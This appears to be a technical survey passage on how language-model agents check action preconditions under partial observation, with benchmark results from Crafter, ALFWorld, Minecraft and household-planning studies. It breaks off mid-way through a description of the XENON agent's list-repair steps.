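# How language-model agents check action preconditions against what they observe, and where their self-verification fails

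## Preconditions, partial observation and the loop an agent runs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in an environment such as a simulated kitchen, a video game or a robot's workspace. The model receives a goal in ordinary language ("bring me the milk") and a description or picture of its surroundings, and it responds with the next action. Most actions have preconditions, or requirements, which are conditions that must be true for the action to work. For example, the fridge must be open before the agent can take milk out of it. An action's effect is whatever it changes when it works. Many agent designs add a self-verification step, in which the model checks its own requirements, plan or results before it continues.

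The vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. Researchers developed it for robots and puzzles long before language models, and people who study language-model agents have mostly kept it.

### What an action needs and what it changes

The usual way of writing down an action comes from STRIPS, a problem solver from the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives every robot action a name, a precondition formula and two lists. Pushing a box from x to y, for example, requires that the box and the robot both be at x. The add list holds the statements the action makes true, and the delete list holds those the program can no longer rely on afterwards. Any statement on neither list is assumed to remain true, which saves a lot of work. An earlier system needed an explicit axiom for everything an action left unchanged, such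 as a box's position when the robot walks across the room, and it might have to prove those things again after every step.

Planners now mostly write actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench*, a benchmark that tests language models on planning questions, give the definition in compact form. A state s is the set of all facts that hold. An action a is a triple ⟨pre(a), add(a), del(a)⟩: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. The action is applicable when every precondition belongs to the current state:

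pre(a) ⊆ s

Carrying out action a in state s produces the next state, t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A goal g is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state produced by the previous one, that ends in a state containing g.

The action "take milk from fridge" has four preconditions: at the fridge, fridge open, milk in the fridge, and hand empty. It adds "holding milk" to the state and deletes "hand empty" and "milk in the fridge". Suppose the full state is {at the fridge, fridge closed, milk in the fridge, hand empty}. The action is not applicable because one precondition, "fridge open", is not in the state. The action "open fridge" deletes "fridge closed" and adds "fridge open". All four preconditions are then in the state, and taking the milk leaves {at the fridge, fridge open, holding milk}.

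A program that has the complete state s can easily test which actions are possible by comparing each action's set of preconditions with s. A language-model agent usually lacks both the complete state and a reliable list of preconditions.

### When part of the state is out of sight

The agent has a partial observation, which leaves out some of the true state. Standing in front of the closed fridge, it can check three of the four preconditions by looking, but it can't yet determine the fourth.

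| Precondition | What the agent sees | Three-valued answer | Closed-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fridge | Fridge within reach | true | true |
| Fridge open | Door shut | false | false |
| Milk in the fridge | Nothing either way | unknown | false |
| Hand empty | Empty gripper | true | true |

The last column follows the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact not on the list as false. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, note that planners usually represent a state this way, by listing only what is true. If the list is complete, the convention is harmless and saves recording every place the milk is not. But if an agent has seen only part of a room, a missing entry can mean either that the fact is false or that the agent has not looked. An agent with such a record may conclude that there is no milk and start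 searching the cupboards.

The direction of the error depends on how the fact is worded. An unopened drawer counts as not empty if the fact is "the drawer is empty", but as having no block in it if the fact is "there is a block in the drawer". Some actions require that something be absent, and for these the closed-world assumption can let an agent act when the precondition is false. In Brafman and Shani's running example, a small grid game, an agent may enter a square only if it holds no monster, or "Wumpus". An agent that applied the assumption to its own observations would judge every unexplored square safe.

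The assumption survives in recent robot systems. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) label each fact about a scene as true, false or unknown, and then treated "unknown" as "false". This probably does less harm in their experiments than it would in the milk example, since they assume that the relevant objects are present and identifiable from the start. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) keep "unknown" as a separate value. Their system stores two yes-or-no entries for each fact, "known true" and "known false", and a fact with neither entry is unknown. In one of their tasks, a robot has to clear out a drawer that is initially closed, so the robot can start without recording the drawer as either empty or full. They criticize systems that use vision-language models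 to evaluate facts because these often assume that the agent can observe everything relevant, and act badly when it lacks the information to decide.

The three values can be defined more exactly using the belief state, which is the set of all world states that fit everything the agent has observed. At the closed fridge, this set has two members, one with milk inside and one without. A fact is true for the agent if it holds in every member, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in only some. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) gives the matching rule that an action is applicable in a belief state if all the possible states satisfy its preconditions. "Open fridge" meets this rule because the door opens whether or not there is milk inside. "Open fridge, then take milk" does not, because it fails in the state without milk. A later section covers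 what an agent should do about an action that works only in some states.

*Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) separately defines two operations that update a belief state. An action replaces each state in the set with the state it would produce. An observation then removes the states that are inconsistent with it. Opening the fridge turns the two closed-door states into two open-door states, and seeing a milk carton on the shelf removes the state without milk. Only one state remains, so the plain test pre(a) ⊆ s works again.

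Recording each fact as true, false or unknown gives a compact summary of the belief state but loses information. Suppose that in the Wumpus game one monster is in one of two squares and a second monster is in one of two others, which makes four possible worlds. An agent that only marks all four squares "unknown" loses the constraint that each pair contains exactly one monster, so its record allows 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

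Other systems assign probabilities to facts. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) asks a vision-language model whether a fact holds, takes the probabilities the model assigns to the words "true" and "false", and normalises them as p = p_true / (p_true + p_false). With 0.6 on "true" and 0.2 on "false", the belief that the fact holds is 0.75. The method treats facts as independent except where constraints link them, such as when two facts exclude each other. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) also defines a belief over facts, but in practice it sets each value to 0 or 1 and leaves maintaining a belief state to future work.

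A belief state also covers only the facts that someone thought to include. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) deals with robots whose model of the world is missing objects, kinds of fact or effects. If the model has no entry for a child lock on the fridge, the robot cannot even mark "locked" as unknown. It has to guess what to add to its model and test those guesses by acting.

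### The test environments

Blocksworld is one of a handful of environments that recur in the experiments. It has a table, blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time and cannot lift a block with another on top of it. Kokel and colleagues count five kinds of fact and four actions in its formal description. Everything in it is visible, so it tests reasoning about preconditions without testing perception.

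Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game. The player sees only a small part of the map, gathers wood, stone and food, and needs the right materials and a nearby table to make tools. Minecraft, a block-building game, poses similar problems in three dimensions, with longer chains of requirements. For example, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron.

Simulated households are closest to the milk example. ALFRED is a set of household tasks that run in AI2-THOR, which renders furnished rooms from the agent's point of view. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) linked these tasks to a text game, so the same kitchen exists both as images and as sentences. ALFWorld has 120 rooms and six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and the agent often has to open drawers and cabinets to find what it needs. Its formal description,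 with 34 kinds of fact and 19 actions, is much larger than Blocksworld's.

Comparing the text and image versions of the same tasks shows how much an agent loses when it has to see and move for itself. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained in 2020, long before today's models, completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms when it worked in text and 19% when it worked from images. With perfect object detection and movement, it completed 37% from images. In unfamiliar rooms, it completed 35% in text, 10% from images, and 26% from images with perfect detection and movement. Most of the gap came from perception and movement rather than the choice of actions, though the experiment does not separate the effects of perception and movement.

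### One turn of the loop

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, describes the agent's work as a cycle around a belief state. The agent uses its belief and goal to plan the next step, turns the plan into an action, observes the changed environment, stores the observation in memory and updates its belief. An error can occur at any stage and carry over into the next cycle.

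In a turn of the milk task in ALFWorld's text form, the environment first describes the room in a sentence or two, placing the agent in the middle and listing the numbered furniture it sees, including a fridge. For an agent with a camera, a 2020 system used an object detector to fill in a sentence template with the objects it found; a vision-language model can take the picture directly. The language model then reasons in writing, perhaps noting that milk is usually in the fridge, and proposes an action, typically in a fixed format. For example, the prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten household skills, such as "go to", "open" and "take", and requires the model to write only a skill after the word "Action:". The environment carries out the action and returns a new description, which is added to the text the model reads on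 the next turn.

If the agent tries to take the milk while the fridge is closed, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens". This message doesn't identify the unmet precondition, and ALFWorld also returns it when an action succeeds without changing anything. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent tends to repeat the same mistake after this message if it always picks its most likely action.

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is the early form of this loop for language models (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the model chooses either an action in the environment or a "thought", a piece of text that is added to the context but does not affect the environment. The context is the whole history of observations, actions and thoughts. On 134 ALFWorld games in unfamiliar rooms, PaLM-540B, a Google model from the same year, succeeded in 71% with the best of six ReAct prompts and averaged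 57% across all six. With the best prompt without thoughts, it succeeded in 45%. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the room. In one game, it failed to register that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept proposing actions that could not work.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues against reading these numbers as proof that written reasoning amounts to checking preconditions. It attributes the performance to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts and actions, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, hurt performance. Nothing in the basic loop computes pre(a) ⊆ s. The agent's belief state is whatever the model infers from the text in its context, and no separate record marks "milk in the fridge" as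 unknown.

### Four places for a check

Designers can add an explicit check to the loop at four points. At the earliest, the model lists what an action requires before taking it. For the milk, the list should have four entries. If the model omits "hand empty", no later test of the list will catch an agent that is still holding a cup.

Once the agent has a list of preconditions, it can check each one against the current observation, in text or in an image, just before acting. This is the applicability test, but each precondition can be judged true, false, or unknown if it depends on something the agent can't currently observe.

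The agent can also have a whole plan checked before it takes the first step. The checker, called the verifier, may be the same language model, another model or a conventional program. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the program that planning researchers commonly use for this. VAL starts from the initial state and works through the plan. At each action it checks that the preconditions hold in the state reached so far, then removes the deleted facts and adds the new ones. After the last action it tests whether the goal holds. If a plan goes to the fridge and takes the milk without opening the door, VAL would reject it at the second action and could advise that "fridge open" has to be true there, without specifying which action would achieve it. VAL was first used in a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

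A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong plan, and VAL is the standard example. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used VAL to score a language model's verdicts on Blocksworld plans. In some runs, they also passed VAL's error reports back to the model that had written the plan. But VAL is sound only relative to the description it is given, including an initial state that someone has to enter. If that description puts milk in the fridge and the fridge is empty, VAL will accept a plan that fails when carried out.

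The last point at which an agent can check an action is after taking it. Zhao and colleagues build this check into their robot's main loop. After every action, the system updates its belief and compares it with the effects it expected. If they don't match, it drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one. After "take milk", for example, the agent should find that it is holding the milk. In the text version of ALFWorld, a success message confirms this. An agent with a camera has to judge whether the carton in its gripper is milk or juice, and if it is wrong, it may falsely report that the task succeeded.

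## Checking an action's requirements in words

When an agent receives its environment as text, it can check an action's requirements by comparing the rules for the action with the description of the current situation. *LLaMA Rider* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, uses a prompt that makes this comparison item by item. For each requirement, the model has to write how many the task needs, how many the player has and how many are still missing. Crafting a furnace takes eight cobblestones in the inventory and a crafting table nearby. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the player has four cobblestones and no table, so four cobblestones and one table are missing. In the other, the player has eleven cobblestones and a table, so nothing is missing and the player can craft the furnace.

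This is the test pre(a) ⊆ s with amounts added and a language model doing the comparison instead of a program. The test is easy for one action and a short list, but a game agent has to repeat it for several candidate actions at each of hundreds of steps, and its rules may come from a long, incomplete text.

### Nine questions before every move

In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) built an agent that uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to play Crafter this way. The agent had no training in the game and no example games to copy. It took its rules from the source file of the paper that introduced Crafter (Hafner, 2021). Wu and colleagues treat the game as new to GPT-4 because, by their account, it was released after the model's training data ended in September 2021.

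The model first turns the paper into a manual. For each paragraph, it answers two questions about whether the paragraph would help a player, and it keeps the paragraph if at least one answer is "yes." It then answers four more questions about each paragraph it kept, including "Write all actions as a numbered list. For each action, list its requirements." In a last query, it merges the answers and removes duplicates. The manual's entry for making a wooden pickaxe, for example, lists wood in the inventory and a table nearby as requirements.

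GPT-4 receives a text description of the game screen instead of the image. A conventional image-matching program recognises the game's fixed set of tiles and lists the nearest object of each kind, with its distance and direction, along with the player's health, food, water and rest levels and the inventory. Wu and colleagues switched this program off at night, when its output was unreliable. During the day the description should be close to correct, so the experiment mostly tests how the model handles requirements rather than how well it perceives the game.

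At every step the model answers nine questions, shortened here except for the eighth:

1. Which objects are in view, and what does each provide and require?
2. What was the player's last action?
3. Does the player meet the requirements for interacting with each object?
4. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
5. Which three sub-tasks should the player follow, and in what order of priority?
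6. What does the top sub-task require, and what should the player do first?
7. Which five actions should the player take, and what does each require?
8. "For each action in the list, are the requirements met?"
9. Which executable action is best?

The questions form a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from one question to another if the second needs the first's answer. Question 8, for example, depends on question 7. The program works through the graph in order and builds a new prompt for each question. The prompt contains the manual, the last two screen descriptions and only the earlier answers that the question directly depends on. For question 8, which asks whether the requirements hold, the prompt therefore includes the five candidate actions and their requirements. Finally, the program looks for one of the game's 17 action names in the last answer and carries out that action.

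Crafter gives one point of reward for each of 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting iron, and adds or subtracts a tenth of a point when the player gains or loses health. SPRING averaged 12.3 points. Human experts average 14.3, and DreamerV3, the best trained agent in the comparison, reached 11.7 after a million training steps. A game can run to 500 steps, which requires 4,500 queries from SPRING, and Wu and colleagues estimate that this costs up to $270 a game.

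### A requirement stated, then lost

Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the agent one at a time and ran each version five times. The table gives the average reward with its standard deviation, and the deepest level the agent reached in the game's seven-level tree of achievements.

| Version (all with GPT-4) | Reward | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|
| Question graph, full manual | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 6 |
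| "Let's think step by step", then the final question | 7.3 ± 4.4 | 5 |
| Same nine questions in a flat list | 4.3 ± 3.9 | 4 |
| Final question alone | 2.4 ± 1.3 | 2 |
| Question graph, table requirement deleted | 9.4 ± 1.8 | 4 |
| Question graph, only the list of actions and requirements | 8.2 ± 0.2 | 4 |
| Question graph, no manual | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1 |

Having the complete manual in the prompt, including the actions' requirements, did almost nothing by itself. When asked only the final question, GPT-4 did about as well as an agent that acts at random, which averages 2.1.

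The flat list is more surprising, because it has the same nine questions as the graph, including the one that checks the requirements. But it keeps all the earlier questions in the prompt, and the model often ignored them by the time it reached the end. In Wu and colleagues' example, the model correctly answers early on that it needs a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone ahead, then leaves that requirement out when it chooses an action. They say the graph avoids this by keeping only the few earlier answers that matter for the current question.

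Five runs are enough to show that the graph beats the flat list, because the eight-point gap is much larger than the spread. They aren't enough to rank the flat list below "think step by step", where the gap is three points and both standard deviations are around four. Wu and colleagues found the forgotten pickaxe by reading the model's answers, and they don't count how often it happened. The comparison also doesn't show whether the length of the text or the irrelevant material in it hurt performance, because the graph reduces both.

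The graph did not make up for using a weaker model. GPT-3.5, given the same nine questions and the full manual, earned a reward of 3.3 ± 2.9, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its poorer understanding of detailed instructions.

### Rules with gaps

To test the effect of one missing requirement, Wu and colleagues deleted the two lines of the manual about needing a nearby table to make a wooden pickaxe. Eleven later achievements depend on that requirement, and the reward fell from 12.3 to 9.4. The agent tried to make the pickaxe away from a table and failed. It turned to making a wooden sword, kept trying, and eventually guessed that it needed a table, which let it continue, but late.

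The rest of the manual may have helped the agent recover. The sword also needs a table, and its lines were probably still there, since the deletion concerned only the pickaxe. An agent would have less information to work from if the text contained nothing similar to the missing requirement.

Some gaps were already in the paper. The manual's entry for placing a table lists wood in the inventory but gives no amount, because Hafner was writing a research paper, not a guide for players. In *AgentKit*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a Crafter agent that can fill such gaps while it plays. It uses SPRING's manual and a similar graph of questions, but also keeps a list of facts that it needs for its current goal and can't find in the manual, and a store of facts it has learnt.

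At each step the model writes what each action requires, what in the current observation might block it, and whether the game allows it now. In the game that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent starts empty-handed and reaches a tree at step 6. It plans to collect wood and place a table, and adds the amount of wood a table uses to its list of unknowns. At step 8 it tries to place the table with one piece of wood and fails.

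Crafter gives no error message at this point. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, explains that trying to place or craft something with too few items has no effect, so the agent has to notice that nothing has changed. AgentKit's prompt therefore tells the model to work out what the last action should have changed and compare that with the new observation. If they differ, the model is to look for a cause in the surroundings, the inventory, the manual and the list of unknowns. Here the model concluded that it had too little wood. The agent gathered more, placed the table, and by step 11 had stored the entry "2 wood for table".

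*Mars* (2024), a benchmark that alters the rules of Crafter, reprints the game's ordinary settings, which require two pieces of wood for a table and four stones for a furnace. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *From Laws to Motivation*, got the same figures by having a language model work out the rules from records of human play. The records included ten successful and ten failed attempts at each achievement, and the model compared the game before and after each action.

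AgentKit also reports a mistake in its store, which lists a stone pickaxe as taking three stones when the game requires one. The model added this entry even though the prompt had asked it to confirm that each new entry wasn't speculation. An overestimate like this is harder to correct than the missing wood, because the agent collects three stones, makes the pickaxe and has no reason to revise the number, even though it spent time on two stones it didn't need. An agent that believes a table takes one piece of wood will at least fail to make the table, which gives it a reason to revise. A later section covers how often models make each kind of error when they write requirements from memory.

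The AgentKit agent averaged a reward of 12.8 ± 2.1 over three games. When Wu and colleagues reran SPRING's published code with GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper version of the model, it scored only 7.1 ± 3.4, far below the original 12.3. They suggest that GPT-4-turbo follows instructions more consistently and so gets stuck where the manual is wrong, while the older model's more erratic choices sometimes got it past the problem. They also found GPT-4-turbo worse at spatial reasoning, but they didn't test whether either difference explains the lower score. AgentKit ran on a mixture of three models, so its lead over the rerun isn't due only to the learning.

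Chen and colleagues measured the effect of better rules more cleanly by running SPRING's graph of nine questions on one model, DeepSeek-V2 (2024), and changing only the text of the rules. The reward was 1.3 ± 0.4 with the action names alone, 7.7 ± 0.8 with the rules from Hafner's paper, and 9.9 ± 1.0 with rules inferred from play records. To explain the gain over the paper's rules, Chen and colleagues point to the crafting recipes, which the paper lacks. The inferred rules also describe what each action changes, so the recipes may not account for the whole difference.

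A complete list of requirements doesn't make an agent use an action. SPRING never placed a stone, an achievement that random play reaches easily. The manual covered the action, but Hafner's paper doesn't present placing stones as useful, so the agent never chose to place one.

### The check on its own

A Crafter score depends on exploration, fighting and luck as well as the requirement check. The applicability task in ACPBench tests only that check. The prompt fully describes a small world and its current state, then asks either whether one action is possible or which of four is. In one example, eight people each hold an item and can swap. Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's ice skates because the description says they hold those items, but she can't trade it to Vic for the necklace because Heidi has it. A program works out the correct answers from the formal rules. Kokel and colleagues wrote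 ten questions in each format for each of 13 worlds, or 130 per format. The longest description has about 4,300 characters, so a model is unlikely to overlook a stated fact because of length.

They ran the test in 2024. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on the multiple-choice ones.

| Model | Yes or no | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 128K (small) | 66% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 82% |
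| GPT-4o | 97% | 89% |
| o1-preview | 93% | 95% |
| o1-preview, no worked examples | 88% | 97% |

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which generates a long chain of working before it answers. It scored 97% by answering 126 of the 130 multiple-choice questions correctly. Its answers suggest that it checks each option in turn before choosing, much as LLaMA Rider's prompt prescribes. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, it averaged about 5,700 tokens (word fragments) per question, while the ordinary models had a limit of 1,024. Its evaluation cost roughly 20 times as much as GPT-4o's. The extra work brought no gain on the yes-or-no questions.

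Training on such questions also helps, though less in worlds the model hasn't trained on. Kokel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight of the worlds. On new problems from those worlds, its yes-or-no score rose from 54% to 99% and its multiple-choice score from 15% to 93%. On the five other worlds, it scored 74% and 62%. The model probably learnt some requirements of particular actions, which don't carry over to new worlds, as well as how to compare requirements with a state.

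The remaining errors cluster in the more complicated worlds. *ProRAC* (2025) reports separate multiple-choice scores for six worlds. GPT-4o scored between 80% and 100% on applicability in five of them, but 40% in Rovers, which has 25 kinds of fact and nine actions. ProRAC's method, which has the language model keep an updated state as it reasons, raised the Rovers score to 90%. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, the same method lowered it from 70% to 60%. If each figure rests on ten questions, as in the original benchmark, the drop is one answer, which is too small to be meaningful, while the rise of five answers is more likely to be real.

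### Longer histories and open answers

ACPBench's applicability questions hand the model a finished state. Agents usually have to work the state out from what they have done so far, and nobody offers them four options. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *ActionReasoningBench*, test both of these. The model gets a starting state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions. For executability, it must either find the first action in the sequence that can't work or list every action that is possible at the end. These are GPT-4o's scores when it had to write out the answer:

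| Question | 1 action | 10 actions | 19 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is true of one object now? | 88% | 82% | 67% |
| What does the next action change? | 83% | 76% | 77% |
| Which actions are possible, or which one fails first? | 27% | 34% | 42% |

The model was much better at tracking the state of the world than at working out which actions were possible in it. The apparent improvement with longer sequences is within the margin of error. Part of the low score comes from the format, because a complete list has to be right about every action. A model that judges single actions correctly 97% of the time would get 20 independent judgements all right only 54% of the time, so GPT-4o's 97% in ACPBench and its 27% here are less contradictory than they look. The grading also adds some noise, since another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked the written answers.

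An agent often doesn't need the complete list of actions that would work. SPRING's eighth question covers five candidate actions, and the agent needs only one correct "yes" to act. Missing an action that would have worked does less harm than attempting one that can't, at least in Crafter, where a failed attempt only wastes a turn.

Handa and colleagues also found two weaknesses that matter for checking preconditions. The models had more trouble with facts that no action changes, such as which rooms connect, as the sequence grew longer. They compare this to the trouble models have finding one item in a long text, and suggest that such facts get overlooked because no action mentions them. As with SPRING's lost pickaxe, the relevant statement is far back in the prompt and nothing since has repeated it. The second weakness is negation, with accuracy about 12% lower on questions about what is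 false than on questions about what is true. Many preconditions are negative, such as that a hand is empty or that a ferry has no car on board.

Indirect effects were harder still. In Blocksworld, for example, a block can't be lifted once another block is put on top of it. Handa and colleagues rewrote some of their descriptions so that facts like this followed from a general rule instead of being listed among an action's effects. They then asked about the resulting states, but not about whether actions could be executed. GPT-4o got none of the written answers right and often didn't mention the indirect facts. It may have been relying on the standard versions of these worlds, which are public and could be in its training data. Handa and colleagues reported a score of 18.4% for o1-preview, which works out to 7 of 38 answers. An agent that gets such a fact wrong will check an action's requirements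 against an incorrect state, even if it has listed those requirements correctly.

All of these scores are from 2024 models. The check was already close to solved then for a short, complete description with a few options to judge, and o1-preview missed only four questions, so the test can do little to distinguish later models. Researchers have since moved to harder tasks. *HeroBench* (2025) has models write a whole plan in one go, without feedback, for a virtual game world with many interlocking rules. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, but even the strongest models of mid-2025 didn't reliably solve the hardest tasks, and scores fell as the chains of requirements got longer and the numerical margins tighter. These tasks require far more than one applicability check, so a failure doesn't show that the check itself went wrong.

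*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses ACPBench-Hard, a successor to ACPBench with eight tasks, including applicability, of 130 questions each. It compares models that answer directly, models that reason first, and models that work inside a coding agent where they can read and write files. The models in the coding agent are instructed to write each state to a file as they go. With these files, as with SPRING's graph, the model doesn't have to search through a long stretch of its own text for the current state. The study concludes that planning involves two distinct abilities, which is a reason to look at applicability scores separately rather than combine them into a single planning score.

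## Missing and superfluous requirements

Comparing an action's requirements with the state s is only useful if the list of requirements is right. If P is the set of the action's real preconditions and L is the agent's list, the agent acts when L ⊆ s, but the action works when P ⊆ s. A requirement is missing if it is in P but not in L, and superfluous if it is in L but not in P. A list can have both faults.

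| | The action would work | The action would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes ahead | Success | Failed action, because the list lacks a requirement |
| The agent holds back | Needless detour, or a goal given up | Correct decision to wait |

If an agent leaves "hand empty" off its list of requirements for fetching milk, it reaches for the milk while holding a cup, and fails. The failure shows that something is wrong, though it may not show which requirement is missing. If the list is complete but also includes the unnecessary requirement "glass on the counter", the agent finds a glass, puts it on the counter and takes the milk. The action works as expected, so the result doesn't reveal the mistake. If there is no glass in the house, the agent wrongly concludes that it can't fetch the milk.

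An agent could disprove the extra requirement only by successfully taking the milk with no glass on the counter, which it never tries if it follows its list. By contrast, the Crafter agents eventually recovered from a deleted table requirement and an underestimate of the wood needed for a table because both errors made an action fail.

The same asymmetry holds for a planning program. Removing a precondition from an action never makes a plan invalid in the planner's model, but adding one can. With too few preconditions, the planner finds plans that fail when the agent carries them out, and with too many it finds longer plans than necessary, or none.

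### Recipes from memory

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early count of both errors. Its Minecraft agent, DECKARD, gets its first list of requirements from Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code. The prompt starts a Python dictionary with finished entries for a diamond and a diamond pickaxe, and Codex writes the entry for another item. Each entry lists the ingredients and their quantities, the tool needed to collect the item, and whether making it takes a crafting table or a furnace. Nottingham and colleagues generated entries for 391 items and compared them with the game's rules.

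| Share of items | All 391 items | 37 tools and their materials |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| Right ingredients and quantities | 55% | 69% |
| Wrongly inserted dependencies | 42% | 8% |
| Missing dependencies | 35% | 26% |

The last two rows count entries, so an entry with one invented ingredient counts the same as an entry with four. An entry can appear in both rows, so between 42% and 77% of all entries had at least one of the two faults, as did between 26% and 34% of the entries for tools.

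Codex invented far fewer requirements for tools, which are among the game's most familiar items, but it left requirements out almost as often. This is possibly because a model guesses at requirements when it knows little about an item, but omits some even for items it knows well. Only about three tools had an invented requirement and about ten had a missing one, so the small fall in omissions could be chance.

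Even a list this poor was much better than none. DECKARD learnt to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million game steps with Codex's list and 32 million without it. It uses the list to decide what to try next, and when it first obtains an item, it records how, which lets it correct mistakes in the list. For example, Codex had predicted that a player could collect glass without tools or crafting, and DECKARD corrected this entry when it eventually made glass. It made glass much sooner when Nottingham and colleagues gave it the true recipes.

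They also deliberately introduced errors into a correct list, in some runs by deleting ingredients, tools or crafting tables, and in others by adding sand as an ingredient where the game requires none. Even at high error rates, DECKARD still learnt to make the pickaxe faster than without a list. If it repeatedly fails to reach the items its list suggests, it stops favouring them and explores from everything it has already obtained, which limits the harm from wrong entries.

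### Household plans

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 language models on household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They ran each plan and sorted its errors by type. A "missing step" means that an action's precondition doesn't hold when the agent reaches that action, for example when the plan takes something out of a box without opening it first. An "additional step" means that an action's intended effect is already true, such as opening a box that is already open. Li and colleagues put errors in the sequence of steps at 45.2%, including 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for additional ones.

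An agent can take an additional step without having a superfluous requirement, for example when it loses track of the state and opens a box that is already open. A superfluous requirement would instead make it search for a glass it doesn't need. The benchmark's step categories wouldn't catch that search, because every step in it is possible and none repeats anything. The 14.2% therefore can't be used to estimate how often models add superfluous requirements.

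The two errors also came from different tests. In one, the model wrote a sequence of actions. In the other, it wrote a series of subgoals (intermediate states), and a search program filled in the actions between them. Each cell below gives the percentage for missing steps, then for additional steps.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, VirtualHome | 15.1 / 2.3 | 14.4 / 1.3 | 12.1 / 2.0 |
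| Actions, BEHAVIOR | 36 / 0 | 25 / 2 | 6 / 3 |
| Subgoals, VirtualHome | 2.4 / 15.7 | 2.7 / 24.6 | 2.7 / 12.1 |
| Subgoals, BEHAVIOR | 37 / 5 | 44 / 4 | 25 / 7 |

Additional steps were common only when models wrote subgoals for VirtualHome. Unlike a missing step, which stops the plan, an additional step often did no harm. In that test, 24.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans included an additional step, but 92% of its plans ran successfully, so at least 16.6% had an additional step and still ran.

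When the models (all from 2024) wrote actions, their input described how the actions work, so a lack of information can't explain all the steps they missed. As with the pickaxe SPRING omitted, a model can have a requirement in its prompt and still fail to plan for it. The reasoning model o1-preview made this error much less often in BEHAVIOR, where tasks average 14.6 steps, but only slightly less often in VirtualHome, where they average 8.8.

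In a separate test, the models wrote the preconditions and effects themselves. Li and colleagues scored each answer against an expert's description, penalising both omissions and additions. The best models reached only 49% in VirtualHome and 70% in BEHAVIOR. In the preconditions, models tended to leave out conditions on an object's own state and to add spatial relations that the action didn't need.

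Li and colleagues then gave the descriptions to a conventional planner and counted how often it found a plan. For VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions matched the experts' less well than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did (34% against 49%), but the planner found plans more often with Gemini's (92% against 81%). Leaving out preconditions makes a plan easier to find, so the planner's success is weak evidence that a description includes all of them. Li and colleagues warn that plans found with preconditions missing may not work in the actual environment.

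### How XENON repairs its list

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents XENON, an agent that starts with a flawed list of requirements and uses experience to correct it. Its language model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025. Across 75 items, 57% of the model's first lists included something unnecessary and 57% left out something necessary. Only 23% had the right ingredients, and 8% had the right quantities too. Because the model is small and the items differ from DECKARD's, these figures don't show that newer models are worse than Codex.

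XENON stores its list as a dependency graph. An arrow from item u to item v, labelled q, means that v requires q units of u. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an item it has never obtained, then follows the arrows backwards to work out everything it still needs.
2. For each of those items, it chooses one of three actions: mine, craft or smelt. It reuses an action that has worked for the item before, or asks the language model to choose. A separate controller program moves the player and reports only success or failure.
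3. When the agent obtains an item for the first time, it deletes the predicted requirements and records what it actually used.
4. After each attempt, it updates its count of successes (S) and failures (F) for that action and item. It rules the action out when F ≥ S + 2.
5. If it has ruled out all three actions for an item, it blames the list. It deletes the item's requirements and copies those of the three most similar items it has obtained, judging similarity by name. It asks for more of each raw material every time it revises the same item.
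6. Once an item's revision count passes three, XENON treats the item as possibly nonexistent and rewrites the lists of everything that depends on it. In case the item is real but difficult to get, it also gives it a catch-all list with eight units of every material the agent has used in crafting.

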